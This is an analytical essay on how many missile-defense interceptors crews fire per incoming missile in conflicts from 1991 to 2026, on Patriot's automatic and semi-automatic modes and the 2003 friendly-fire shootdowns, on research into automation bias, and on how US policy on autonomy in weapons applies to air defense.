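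In February 1991 President George H. W. Bush said that Patriot had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. The Army later claimed 80 percent success in Saudi Arabia and 50 percent in Israel, then lowered these figures to 70 and 40 percent. In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found the strongest kind of evidence for a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements. Theodore Postol of MIT, who studied television footage with George Lewis, put the success rate below 10 percent and possibly at zero.

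These figures measure different things. The auditors' 9 percent is the share of engagements with good evidence of a kill, so the true rate could be higher. The Army's figures depended on judgments about ground damage and on whether a Scud that Patriot knocked off course or broke apart counted as a success. Postol's depend on how well a television camera can capture a collision at several kilometers a second.

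Even the Army's revised figures imply a low single-shot kill probability, p. If three independent shots stopped 70 percent of the Scuds, p was about 0.33, and if four stopped 40 percent, p was about 0.12. The shots were probably not independent, because a Scud that broke up in flight could confuse every interceptor in the salvo in the same way. Firing four interceptors per missile, a large salvo, did not make up for this problem.

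### June 2025

When Iran attacked Al Udeid, President Trump said the defenders had shot down 13 of 14 missiles. Libertarian Institute's *Symbolic Iran Missile Attack on US Base* puts the number Iran fired at 19. General Caine called the defense the largest single Patriot engagement in U.S. history but did not say how many interceptors the defenders fired, and *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists the number as undisclosed. Unofficial figures range from about 30 to about 50 interceptors, or 2.3 to 3.8 for each of the 13 missiles reported shot down. This was an easy case for the defense because Iran had warned the United States in advance.

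The same conflict gives a rough ratio for THAAD, which intercepts at higher altitudes than Patriot. According to CSIS, Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel, and U.S. forces used more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 of the Navy's SM-3s against them. TWZ, a defense news site, reported General Rafferty's statement that the Army's air defenders in the region had successfully engaged 125 ballistic missiles during the war.

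If both numbers are right, the crews can't have fired two THAADs at every missile, because 150 interceptors would have been enough for only 75 missiles. Patriot crews account for some of the 125, but probably not many. A ratio of 1.2 to 1.4 is about what shoot-look-shoot would use with a good interceptor, and THAAD has more time than Patriot to check whether the first shot hit before firing again. Nobody has published the firing doctrine, though, and "more than 150" could mean a larger number.

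The SM-3 seems to have done worse. TWZ's *150 THAAD Ballistic Missile Interceptors Fired By U.S* relays a Wall Street Journal report that some in the Pentagon worried the interceptor had destroyed fewer targets than expected. In October 2024, the Navy said only that it had fired "a dozen" interceptors and hit "a handful" of missiles. Arms Control Wonk, a blog by arms control researchers, cites that statement as typical of how little open data there is.

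### The Iran war of 2026

Defenders used far more interceptors in the war that began on 28 February 2026 than in any earlier one. By 30 March, Iran had launched almost 1,200 ballistic missiles and 4,000 Shahed drones at Gulf countries, and the defenders had used at least 2,400 interceptors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026). The article's launch totals come from official reports that are not comprehensive.

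Dividing 2,400 interceptors by 1,200 missiles gives exactly two interceptors per missile. *Iranian attacks have nearly depleted air defence missile stocks in Gulf states* (Diakonov, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, mentions a doctrine of two interceptors per target. If Bloomberg's journalists got 2,400 by doubling the number of missiles, the ratio reflects only their assumption and is not evidence of how many interceptors were fired.

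Another estimate from the same war, in the article *$6m fireworks*, certainly rests on assumed firing rates. It starts from the 887 missiles and 2,581 drones that Gulf countries reported destroying with American help. It assumes two interceptors per missile and one for every 20 drones, since aircraft or cheaper weapons shoot down most drones, which gives about 1,900 interceptors.

The best-known estimates of American interceptor use come from CSIS. *Last Rounds?*, which CSIS published at the ceasefire in April, uses budget data to estimate the prewar stock of Patriot missiles. It starts with the missiles that the Pentagon bought for its own forces over the past 20 years. It subtracts 5 percent for training and tests, then the missiles that U.S. forces fired in earlier campaigns or gave to Ukraine, which leaves 2,330. The count includes about a thousand older PAC-3s but leaves out up to 400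 PAC-2s that may still be in stock.

Estimating how many of these the Army fired is harder. CSIS combined Pentagon figures with data from Gulf countries, the list of units in the region and "historical employment patterns." Small Wars Journal (2026) gives the result as 1,060 to 1,430 in the first 39 days, or 27 to 37 a day, which is 45 to 61 percent of the stock. The range is wide mainly because nobody outside the governments knows how the United States and its partners divided the work. Because past practice is one of the inputs, nobody can use the total to calculate how many interceptors American crews fired per missile.

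The ceasefire collapsed over the summer, and CSIS updated its figures in July. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports the new estimate as 759 to 827 Patriots left, which means U.S. forces had used roughly 1,500 to 1,570, or about 65 percent of the stockpile. Over the same period, THAAD interceptors fell from 452 to between 234 and 278. The July range for Patriot is much narrower than the April one, although the true numbers are still secret. A U.S. official told ABC News that the figures were roughly in line with estimated use (*US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates*, 2026). In late August, the Associated Press also reported that about 1,500 had been used (*Iran war has burned through 65% of US Patriot missiles*, Gulf News, 2026).

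General Rafferty's total for the 2026 war, over 1,200 threats "neutralized," doesn't help establish how many interceptors were fired per missile. It combines ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones, and the Army has other weapons for drones.

### Jordan, 8–9 September 2026

Iran's attack one night in September on Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, which U.S. forces use, is a better test because the number of missiles is fairly certain. Reuters dates the strike to Tuesday, 8 September, and Jordan's army announced it on Wednesday as having happened in the past few hours. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the army said that its air defenses had engaged 20 ballistic missiles and destroyed 18, while two fell in unpopulated areas. American accounts also put the number at about 20.

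Reports of Iran's attack on a base in Jordan disagree about how many interceptors were fired. *Iran attack on base in Jordan damaged American military aircraft* (Ali, 2026) cites a U.S. official who told Reuters that American forces had fired roughly 30 Patriots. About a week after the attack, the Wall Street Journal, citing American and regional officials, published a much higher figure. Teknisk Ukeblad's *WSJ*, a Norwegian summary of that article, gives it as 70 or more interceptors, and Walla's *כמות מיירטים של שבוע שלם* (2026), an Israeli summary, gives it as up to 70 Patriots. *США потратили почти 80 ракет-перехватчиков для отражения одного удара Ирана* (Balakirev, 2026), written for Russian state television, gives it as 60 to 70 Patriots and more than a dozen THAADs. These three versions are consistent, but they all rely on the same newspaper article, so they count as one source.

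The Journal's figure is probably the better one because it came later, from several officials, and separates the two types of interceptor. The official who spoke to Reuters may have had an early or partial count. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal's *До пів мільярда доларів за одну ніч* (2026) gave a third range, from 60 to over 100, the morning after the attack, which is best treated as an early guess. *MWM* (2026), from RT, another Russian state outlet, reports that more than 80 Patriots were fired in a separate attack on Jordan on the night of 31 August. Its source is Military Watch Magazine, and the claim needs better support.

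The estimate of Patriot's effectiveness that night depends on whether 30 or 65 is the right count. If the defense did stop 90 percent of the missiles, the shots were independent, and THAAD is ignored, we can estimate p, the probability that a single Patriot interceptor stops its target. If crews fired three Patriots at each missile, p was about 0.54. If they fired 30 in all, one at half of the missiles and two at the other half, p was about 0.83. A p of 0.54 would be disappointing, and 0.83 would be about what Wilkening said designers were hoping for.

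The 90 percent figure is also doubtful. Jordan's count implies that no missile reached the base, yet the U.S. official said the attack tore a wing off an A-10 and lightly damaged about eight F-15s. One possible reason, according to the Journal's report, is that the missiles carried cluster warheads, which split into several projectiles near the target. A defense can hit such a missile and still fail to stop everything it carried.

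Such warheads also shorten the battlespace. The interceptor has to arrive before the warhead opens, which in effect raises the keep-out altitude and leaves less time to check the result of one shot before firing the next. Defenders would predictably respond with more and larger salvos. Earlier in the summer, Iran had attacked three bases in Jordan with missiles that could suddenly change course, which also forced U.S. crews to use scarce interceptors, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Jerusalem Post.

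### One interceptor in Ukraine, several in the Gulf

Ukrainian crews reportedly fire far fewer interceptors per missile. Robert Hamilton, a retired U.S. Army colonel, told PBS that Ukraine had received only about 600 Patriot interceptors in four and a half years and had become very effective at "one missile knocking down one missile." He had also heard from Ukrainian specialists back from the Gulf that some American partners there fired four to eight Patriots at a single Iranian ballistic missile. He attributed this to larger stocks and less experience.

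Video footage offers weak support for the same conclusion. The EurAsian Times (2026) compares footage of a Kyiv brigade firing one Patriot at each ballistic missile in February 2026 with footage from Qatar that shows several interceptors per missile. Other accounts are less clear. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, cites a Times of London report that Ukrainians use one or two interceptors even against ballistic missiles. According to the UNITED24 headline, eight missiles were fired at one drone. Euromaidan Press' *800 US interceptors spent in three Middle East days* says that ballistic missiles often take more than one interceptor each.

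The size of the stocks explains a good deal of why Ukraine fired fewer interceptors per missile than others did, so the difference does not by itself show that the others wasted theirs. Russia launched about 900 ballistic missiles at Ukraine in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press, so 600 interceptors over the whole war could not have covered even that one year. Atkinson and Kress found that a defense with fewer interceptors than incoming missiles stops the most by firing only one at each missile it engages.

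According to Diakonov's summary, the Gulf states had fewer than 2,800 Patriot missiles before the war, or about 2.3 for each ballistic missile that Iran launched at them in the first month. They also had American batteries beside them. A commander who has that many interceptors and expects a short war has little reason to accept a 30 percent chance that a missile gets through when a second shot cuts that chance to 9 percent. Fortune (2026) describes firing two or three interceptors per target as typical military doctrine.

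Hamilton's figure of four to eight interceptors per missile cannot have been the average in the Gulf. If the Gulf states had fired every Patriot missile they owned, U.S. forces had fired CSIS's high estimate of 1,430 plus all 400 of the old PAC-2s, and none had been fired at drones, the total would be 4,630 interceptors for nearly 1,200 missiles, or 3.9 each. The real figure must be well below that, unless the defenders let a large share of the missiles fall without firing at them. The United Arab Emirates alone had engaged 433 ballistic missiles by 31 March, according to Janes (2026). Firing six Patriots at each would have taken 2,598, nearly the combined stock of all the Gulf states.

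Reports of very large salvos, if true, describe only some engagements or crews. The shot counts may also be misleading. If two batteries each fire two interceptors at the same missile, someone on the ground sees four launches and can't tell whether they reflect a doctrine of firing four or poor coordination. Several interceptors in one video may also be heading for different missiles.

Other differences between the two wars explain less:

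- **Type of missile.** Iran's cluster warheads and course changes make a second interceptor more useful. But Russia's Iskander also maneuvers late in its flight, and Ukraine faces it with one.
- **Size of the raid.** Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, according to CSIS, and crews had little time to look between shots. Russia's average in 2025 was two or three a day, but it groups them into large attacks.
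- **Consequences of a leak.** These were serious in both wars. An Iranian strike on 17 July hit a housing unit on a U.S. base in Jordan and killed three soldiers, according to The Jerusalem Post. Russian missiles that get through hit cities.

Interception rates would be better evidence than any of these, but they are hard to compare. CSIS's July update, Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, calls the rates against Iran high but not perfect and gives no percentage. After one large attack on Ukraine in the summer of 2026, President Zelenskyy said the military had intercepted only one ballistic missile because it had no Patriot interceptors, according to Michigan Public's *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (2026). A rate like that reflects how many missiles nobody fired at, so it doesn't measure how well one interceptor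 does against one missile. Footage is biased toward successes, because brigades publish their hits.

The cost of each additional missile stopped is a rough way to judge the size of a salvo. At $3.9 million per interceptor and p = 0.7, that cost is about $19 million for the second interceptor, $62 million for the third, over $200 million for the fourth and about $25 billion for the eighth. A second interceptor is easy to justify when a missile is heading for a base full of fighter jets, and a third is at least defensible. Firing eight makes sense only if p is very low. At p = 0.3, the eighth would cost about $160 million per additional missile stopped, which is high but no longer absurd.

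The calculation leaves out what each interceptor would have been worth later. Counting that value, the Gulf states may well have fired too many in the first days, since Iran kept launching for weeks and the Gulf states' stocks were nearly gone by the end of March. If so, they misjudged how long the war would last, which is harder to get right than the size of a salvo.

### The claim about automatic mode

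In March 2026 a different explanation spread, that crews had used so many interceptors because they left Patriot in automatic mode. It came from a report in The Times, relayed by UNITED24 Media. Ukrainian personnel who had seen the Gulf defenses said crews there sometimes left air defense systems in automated mode while they sought cover, whereas Ukrainian operators stay in manual control. In the same report, Ukrainians described SM-6 missiles, which cost around $6 million each, being fired at Shahed drones worth about $70,000.

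The claim about automation, as relayed, concerns air defense systems in the Gulf and doesn't mention American batteries or even Patriot. The Congressional Research Service's statement that the U.S. Army no longer uses Patriot's automatic mode contradicts the claim only if the crews were American rather than from a Gulf state. Hamilton, whose information also comes from Ukrainian specialists, blamed allies and partners for the large salvos.

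Official or independent evidence on the other accusation, that expensive interceptors were fired at cheap drones, is mixed. CSIS found that the United States had rarely used Patriot or SM-6 against such drones, but that the Gulf states may have done so early in the war. This is consistent with a few expensive shots that shocked the Ukrainians who saw them but had a much smaller effect on the totals.

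The reasoning also has a gap, because on Patriot, at least in the 1987 design, the method of fire is set separately from the mode. A battery set to fire salvos of two does so in either mode. Automatic mode could still raise the total indirectly. A crew in a shelter can't confirm kills, so the software may fire again at threats that are already destroyed. It would also engage drones that an operator might have left to a cheaper weapon. But the missile cutoffs that hold back a reserve worked only in automatic mode, so a crew that had set them properly would have saved interceptors by staying in that mode.

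The Ukrainian officers have more combat experience with Patriot against ballistic missiles than almost anyone, so their account deserves some weight. They also have an interest in the subject, since Zelenskyy has argued, according to CSIS, that Ukraine gets fewer Patriots when other countries use them up against Iran. Some Gulf crews probably did leave systems unattended, but this probably explains little of the overall use, because the normal doctrine of two interceptors per missile already accounts for most of the 2,400.

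### Shrinking stocks and firing doctrine

Short supply creates pressure to fire fewer interceptors per missile. Lockheed Martin makes about 600 of the newest Patriot interceptors a year, about half of them for allies, and plans to reach 2,000 a year by 2030. Zelenskyy said in early March that more than 800 had been used in the Middle East in three days. With about 300 a year going to U.S. forces, replacing the 1,500 they fired would take five years. (ABC News gives U.S. production as 183 a year, which may be the number due to arrive in American stocks this year.) Al-Monitor's *Factbox-What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026) reports that some European countries are holding on to missiles they may need themselves, so Ukraine can't count on those either.

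Analysts expect the shortage to change firing doctrine. Park writes that it may force the United States and its partners to take more risks with interceptions, and Army Times (2026) gives possible examples, such as saving interceptors or defending only against the highest-value threats. *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) presents former Israeli general Eran Ortal's view of how interception policy may change. None of these sources documents a new rule.

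American officials have given mixed signals about whether munitions shortages are a problem. The Pentagon's inspector general told Congress in September that the Iran war had caused "strategic inventory shortfalls," according to Ammon News' *US military says Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026). In an interview aired the day before, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands U.S. forces in the region, dismissed worries about running short of munitions to defend against Iranian attacks, according to CBS News' *Admiral Brad Cooper says he's "not concerned at all" about munition shortage* (2026).

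The closest thing to a documented change is in which country fires the interceptors. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Israel had taken some missile defense batteries offline for maintenance, and that an administration official expected the United States to use an even greater share of the interceptors if fighting resumed. The Pentagon replied that both countries had carried the burden equitably.

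The night of 8 September is the best available clue to how U.S. crews fire when stocks are depleted, and it doesn't suggest that they conserve interceptors. By CSIS's estimate, they had fewer than 850 Patriot interceptors left worldwide. If the Journal's figure is right, they still fired three or more at each missile, and 13 such nights would use up the rest. If the official who spoke to Reuters was right, they fired an average of 1.5 per missile, and only one at some missiles, as in Ukraine.

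## What operators do during an automated engagement

A firing doctrine settles most choices before an attack, and the crew handles the rest while threats are in the air. In a Patriot battery, three soldiers do this from the engagement control station, a shelter on the back of a truck. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes their jobs. The tactical control officer, usually a lieutenant, decides whether to fire. The tactical control assistant, normally a sergeant, switches the launchers from standby to operate and presses the "engage" switch. The third soldier handles communications.

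Under the U.S. Army's 1987 manual, the operator at one console starts and monitors engagements, and the operator at the other makes sure the battery doesn't fire at friendly aircraft.

### What the screen shows and what a crew can stop

The main display shows each track as a symbol that shows the software's label for it. The left side of a second display lists threats waiting for an interceptor, and the right side lists those with interceptors already in the air. When the operator selects a track, the screen also shows the threatened place and the seconds left to launch. An alert appears the first time fewer than ten seconds remain.

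The software re-sorts the ranked list of tracks every second, but the screen keeps the old order until the operator presses a button to refresh it, so a busy operator may be working from an outdated ranking. A blinking track number warns that the order has changed from that point down.

The crew can intervene at several points, and doing nothing has different results in the two modes.

| Stage | What the crew can do | Doing nothing in semi-automatic mode | Doing nothing in automatic mode |
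|---|---|---|---|
| The software labels a track hostile | Query the aircraft again or change the label | The threat joins the list | The threat joins the list |
| The threat is on the list | Withhold approval or put the launchers on standby | No launch | Launch |
| The interceptor is in the air | Abort it | Interception | Interception |

Switching off the radar also destroys every missile the battery has in flight, but the battery then loses all its tracks. If an interceptor flies for 20 seconds, as in the earlier example, the crew has at most 20 seconds after launch to abort the shot. Aborting a shot at a real missile wastes the interceptor and may leave no time to fire another.

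Operators who must approve each engagement have little time for each one when there are many threats. A crew with Caine's two minutes, facing a raid of 20 missiles like the one in Jordan in September, would have six seconds per missile. An operator who watches and can interrupt doesn't have to act on most threats, but has to spot the rare mistaken engagement before the software fires.

Suppose an operator reacts in time in nine cases out of ten. In semi-automatic mode, where the operator must approve each launch, one real missile in ten gets no interceptor. In automatic mode, where the battery fires unless the operator stops it, it fires at one in ten of the friendly aircraft that the software has mislabeled, even if the operator recognizes every one of them. This difference shrinks if the operator approves whatever the software recommends, because semi-automatic mode then works like automatic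 mode with a delay.

### Three friendly-fire cases in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the main job of Patriot batteries was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was descending toward its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The battery's software had labeled the jet an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the crew. The crew queried the jet electronically, got no reply, and fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed.

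The board found many contributory causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado because they covered missile types from all over the world. The jet's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit may have given no warning of it. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighboring battery.

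The board also blamed firing doctrine and training, which taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. It found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the decision time as less than ten seconds, which may count only the last part of the sequence. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but it could have killed the Patriot crew if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

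U.S. Central Command's own investigation concluded that the crew had followed procedures and was not negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Patriot crew did not fire. The Defense Science Board (2005) wrote in a summary of its study of Patriot's performance that the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. Central Command's first account did not explain why the radar had locked on or how the software had labeled the jet.

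After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could then stay in automatic mode without firing until someone made a launcher ready, which was meant to give people a chance to check the target again.

On 2 April, two Patriot batteries and their battalion's command center mistook a U.S. Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for an Iraqi missile. According to Central Command's summary, as reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the reports from the two batteries made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The command center ordered two interceptors launched, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

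In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the incidents, gives a different account of the launch. Radar interference had produced a false ballistic missile track. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor had no missile to hit, but its seeker found the F/A-18.

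The two accounts may describe the same order, since making the launchers ready amounted to ordering a launch. If Hawley is right, the second look failed because the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Hawley's account should carry more weight on this point because he worked from the classified inquiry reports, but he published it 14 years after the event.

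The agreement between the two batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. If three stations each independently made such an error one time in ten, all three would be wrong only one time in a thousand. But stations that run the same software and pick up the same interference may all be wrong almost as often as a single station.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks the board judged him in hindsight and that a reprimand was unwarranted. The Washington Post reported that Central Command planned no punishment.

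### What the inquiries found and what changed

The Defense Science Board's task force identified problems common to the incidents. The encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone." Patriot also ran largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software. This way of operating suited heavy missile attacks much better than the conditions of that war.

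How far an operator should trust an alarm depends on both the software's error rate and the number of friendly aircraft in the sky for each enemy missile. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Two false alarms in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,500, but two of the 11 engagements by U.S. crews, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. Many flights never came near a battery, so the error rate for those that did was higher. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles at the defended areas, the same two errors would have made up about 1 percent of engagements.

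The Board's task force wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The changes came in stages:

- **During the war.** After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for this to be practical. Iraq launched no more of them at Patriot's areas, so nobody learned what the rule would have cost.
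- **By late 2004.** The Army added satellite radios at battalion command posts, along with software to identify and sort aircraft better, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004).
- **From 2005.** The Army tested a fire coordination center in the battalion command post, modeled on the combat information center of an Aegis ship. It was meant to make the firing decisions in place of two people in a van.
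- **Later.** Crews learned to query the software's labels, and their training included incidents like those of 2003. The Army also stopped using automatic mode, as the Congressional Research Service reported in 2026.

In the 2006 test of the new software and the coordination center, friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent," Hawley wrote. The Army's evaluators concluded that the training standard did not fully prepare operators for the demands of the new software. By 2017, according to Hawley, training was not substantially longer, and similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

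### Hawley's research on Patriot crews

Hawley's team began its study in 2004, when Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defense center, asked how to keep crews alert. Vane described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The researchers read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system, and watched crews train and operate. Their findings rest on expert judgment about two incidents and on a wider record of tests and practice, since they did not run a controlled experiment.

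The first problem they identified was vigilance. As Patriot's software took over more of the work, operators went from controlling engagements to supervising them. People find it hard to stay alert for hours while nothing unusual happens, and someone who has only been watching is slower to notice a problem and take over than someone who has been doing the work.

The second was over-trust. Operational tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes mislabeled tracks, but training did not cover this. Patriot's apparent success in 1991 made crews trust it even more. Automatic mode also gave them few chances to intervene. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the mode's engagement logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to defend against a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space, where there would be far fewer friendly aircraft to mistake for missiles.

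The third was training. The Army's board criticized "rote drills" that replaced judgment, and units tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a July 2003 Army briefing that said 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles had let some of the skills for keeping track of all aircraft decline.

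Such explanations are easy to construct after an accident. Hawley had warned against relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper, which partly answers this objection. A senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. But the paper was not published until 2005, and knowing the kinds of error to expect is not enough to estimate how often they will happen, a distinction Hawley makes himself.

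He concludes that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, because a person at the console adds little if they can't tell when the software is wrong. He does not conclude that people should approve every shot, because he considers a high level of automation necessary against large missile attacks, when operators who trust the software too little can also cause failures.

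### A trainer for judgment

Graves and colleagues, working for the Army Research Institute, tried to teach the judgment that Hawley found missing. They interviewed 25 trainers and leaders at the Army's air defense school and 30 in operational units. They then built the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer, a set of computer lessons in which events in an imaginary air battle over the southeastern United States force learners to make decisions. The lessons scored how learners gathered, ranked and interpreted information. They used no classified information and did not simulate Patriot's controls in detail.

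In a trial of the training, tactical control assistants and warrant officers from the 108th Air Defense Artillery Brigade at Fort Bragg rated their own skills before and after. Ratings rose in all 11 areas, and the increase was statistically significant in six. If the training had no effect, about one in 20 such tests would give a false positive, so six out of 11 is very unlikely to be luck.

It is unclear whether the ratings measure skill, since soldiers who have just completed a course may feel more skilled without being better at rejecting false tracks. Hawley had warned about this kind of evidence because operators new to a system often "don't know what they don't know." A stronger test would insert false tracks into the simulated air battles that the Army already uses to certify units, and compare crews that had and had not used the trainer.

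The trial also left out the people who usually make the firing decision, because all the tactical control officers that Graves and colleagues observed were lieutenants. A lieutenant's basic course includes 12 weeks of technical training, only part of it on Patriot, while a new warrant officer takes a 35-week course after years as a sergeant. Lieutenants may gain more from the trainer than warrant officers because they have more to learn, or less because they lack the background to follow it.

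### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice against other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task in which students watched gauges and responded to events. Some students had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. When the aid failed to flag an event, they responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and they had been told the gauges were always right.

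Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance was greatest among those with a little knowledge and leveled off among those with the most. If the same holds for soldiers, a short introduction to the software could make an operator's judgment worse before longer training improves it.

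Neither experiment tested air defense crews under fire, so the percentages don't apply to them. The students also had perfect gauges to check, and a Patriot crew has nothing like that. In the Tornado case, the crew saw a missile symbol, queried the aircraft and got no answer, so almost all the evidence they had supported the software. Less automation bias might not have saved the jet, but a working link to headquarters or the missing identification codes might have.

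### Errors people make without the software's help

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded the airliner as climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending toward the ship, and the captain ordered two missiles fired. The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress had probably led the crew to misread the data.

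Defenders of automation can fairly point out that a person approved that launch and that following the machine's data would have saved the airliner. Hawley lists the same incident as an early warning about people working with automated systems. Both readings fit the facts, because the crew's complex display showed the airliner's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, which they had to work out by comparing numbers in the middle of a battle.

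On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected safely, as Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy released its findings in December 2025. It faulted the captain's decision to fire and found that he had a poor grasp of the situation, that his team had not helped him regain it, and that the ship had trained too little with the rest of its carrier group. Investigators had found similar weaknesses in the Patriot units of 2003, but on the Gettysburg a person decided to fire.

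### What approval costs in leakers

Human approval can also let missiles through, because an operator may hesitate, run out of time or reject a real threat. How much this matters depends on what is in the sky. Suppose that a crew's approval step stops half of the shots at friendly jets that the software has mislabeled, but that 5 percent of real missiles get no interceptor because approval comes too late or not at all. The crew fires a salvo of two at each of the remaining missiles, with p = 0.7.

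| Situation | Leakers, software alone | Leakers, with approval | Jets fired on, software alone | Jets fired on, with approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 missiles, 2 mislabeled jets | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 missiles, 2 mislabeled jets | 9.0 | 13.6 | 2 | 1 |

In the first case, which resembles 2003, requiring approval spares one jet but lets through 0.4 more leakers. In the second, it spares one jet but lets through 4.6 more, which may kill far more people than the jet carries. The crew and its error rates are the same in both cases, so no single rule about approval suits every attack.

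A commander could use automatic mode only for ballistic missiles, as the Army's 1997 manual advised, and require approval for aircraft. This would prevent many of the leakers that requiring approval for every target would allow, but it relies on the software to tell missiles from aircraft. The batteries that shot down the F/A-18 were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles only, and the software had labeled the false track a ballistic missile.

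## Whether setting the rules in advance is human judgment over each engagement

A crew that approves every launch may have a few seconds to decide on each incoming missile, and a crew in automatic mode may approve none. Either way, people made most of the choices earlier, when they listed the places to defend, wrote the firing doctrine and picked the mode. Many governments have promised to keep human judgment or human control over weapons. What that promise means for air defense depends largely on whether those earlier choices count as human judgment or control.

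### The American directive

The main U.S. text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires the Pentagon to design weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive doesn't define an appropriate level, but it names commanders as well as operators and refers to the use of force without mentioning individual engagements. An officer who writes a firing rule the day before a raid can therefore be the one exercising that judgment.

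The directive classifies weapons by who selects the targets. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An *operator-supervised* weapon is an autonomous weapon that an operator can step in and stop.

A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a general class, such as one model of aircraft, does not. A commander who tells a battery to engage every ballistic missile heading for an air base has therefore not selected targets as the directive defines it. By these definitions, a Patriot battery in automatic mode or an Aegis ship in Auto-Special is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

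Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from this review if they engage *materiel* targets in local defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks" on an installation with people in it or a ship or vehicle with people on board. The battery doesn't have to be on the installation it protects. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements on human judgment, testing and training. U.S. policy thus treats writing a rule as exercising less judgment than choosing a target, but it accepts that a rule plus a supervising operator can provide enough judgment for this kind of defense.

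A Patriot battery guarding an air base fits the exemption well, but one guarding a town may not, because a town is hardly an "installation" in the usual military sense. The directive also leaves the meaning of "materiel" to a Pentagon dictionary and doesn't say whether a crewed aircraft counts.

Doctrine can also determine whether a weapon is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons can run fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict how crews use them. The U.S. Army's Patriot looks like an example, if the Army has stopped using a fully autonomous mode that the software still has.

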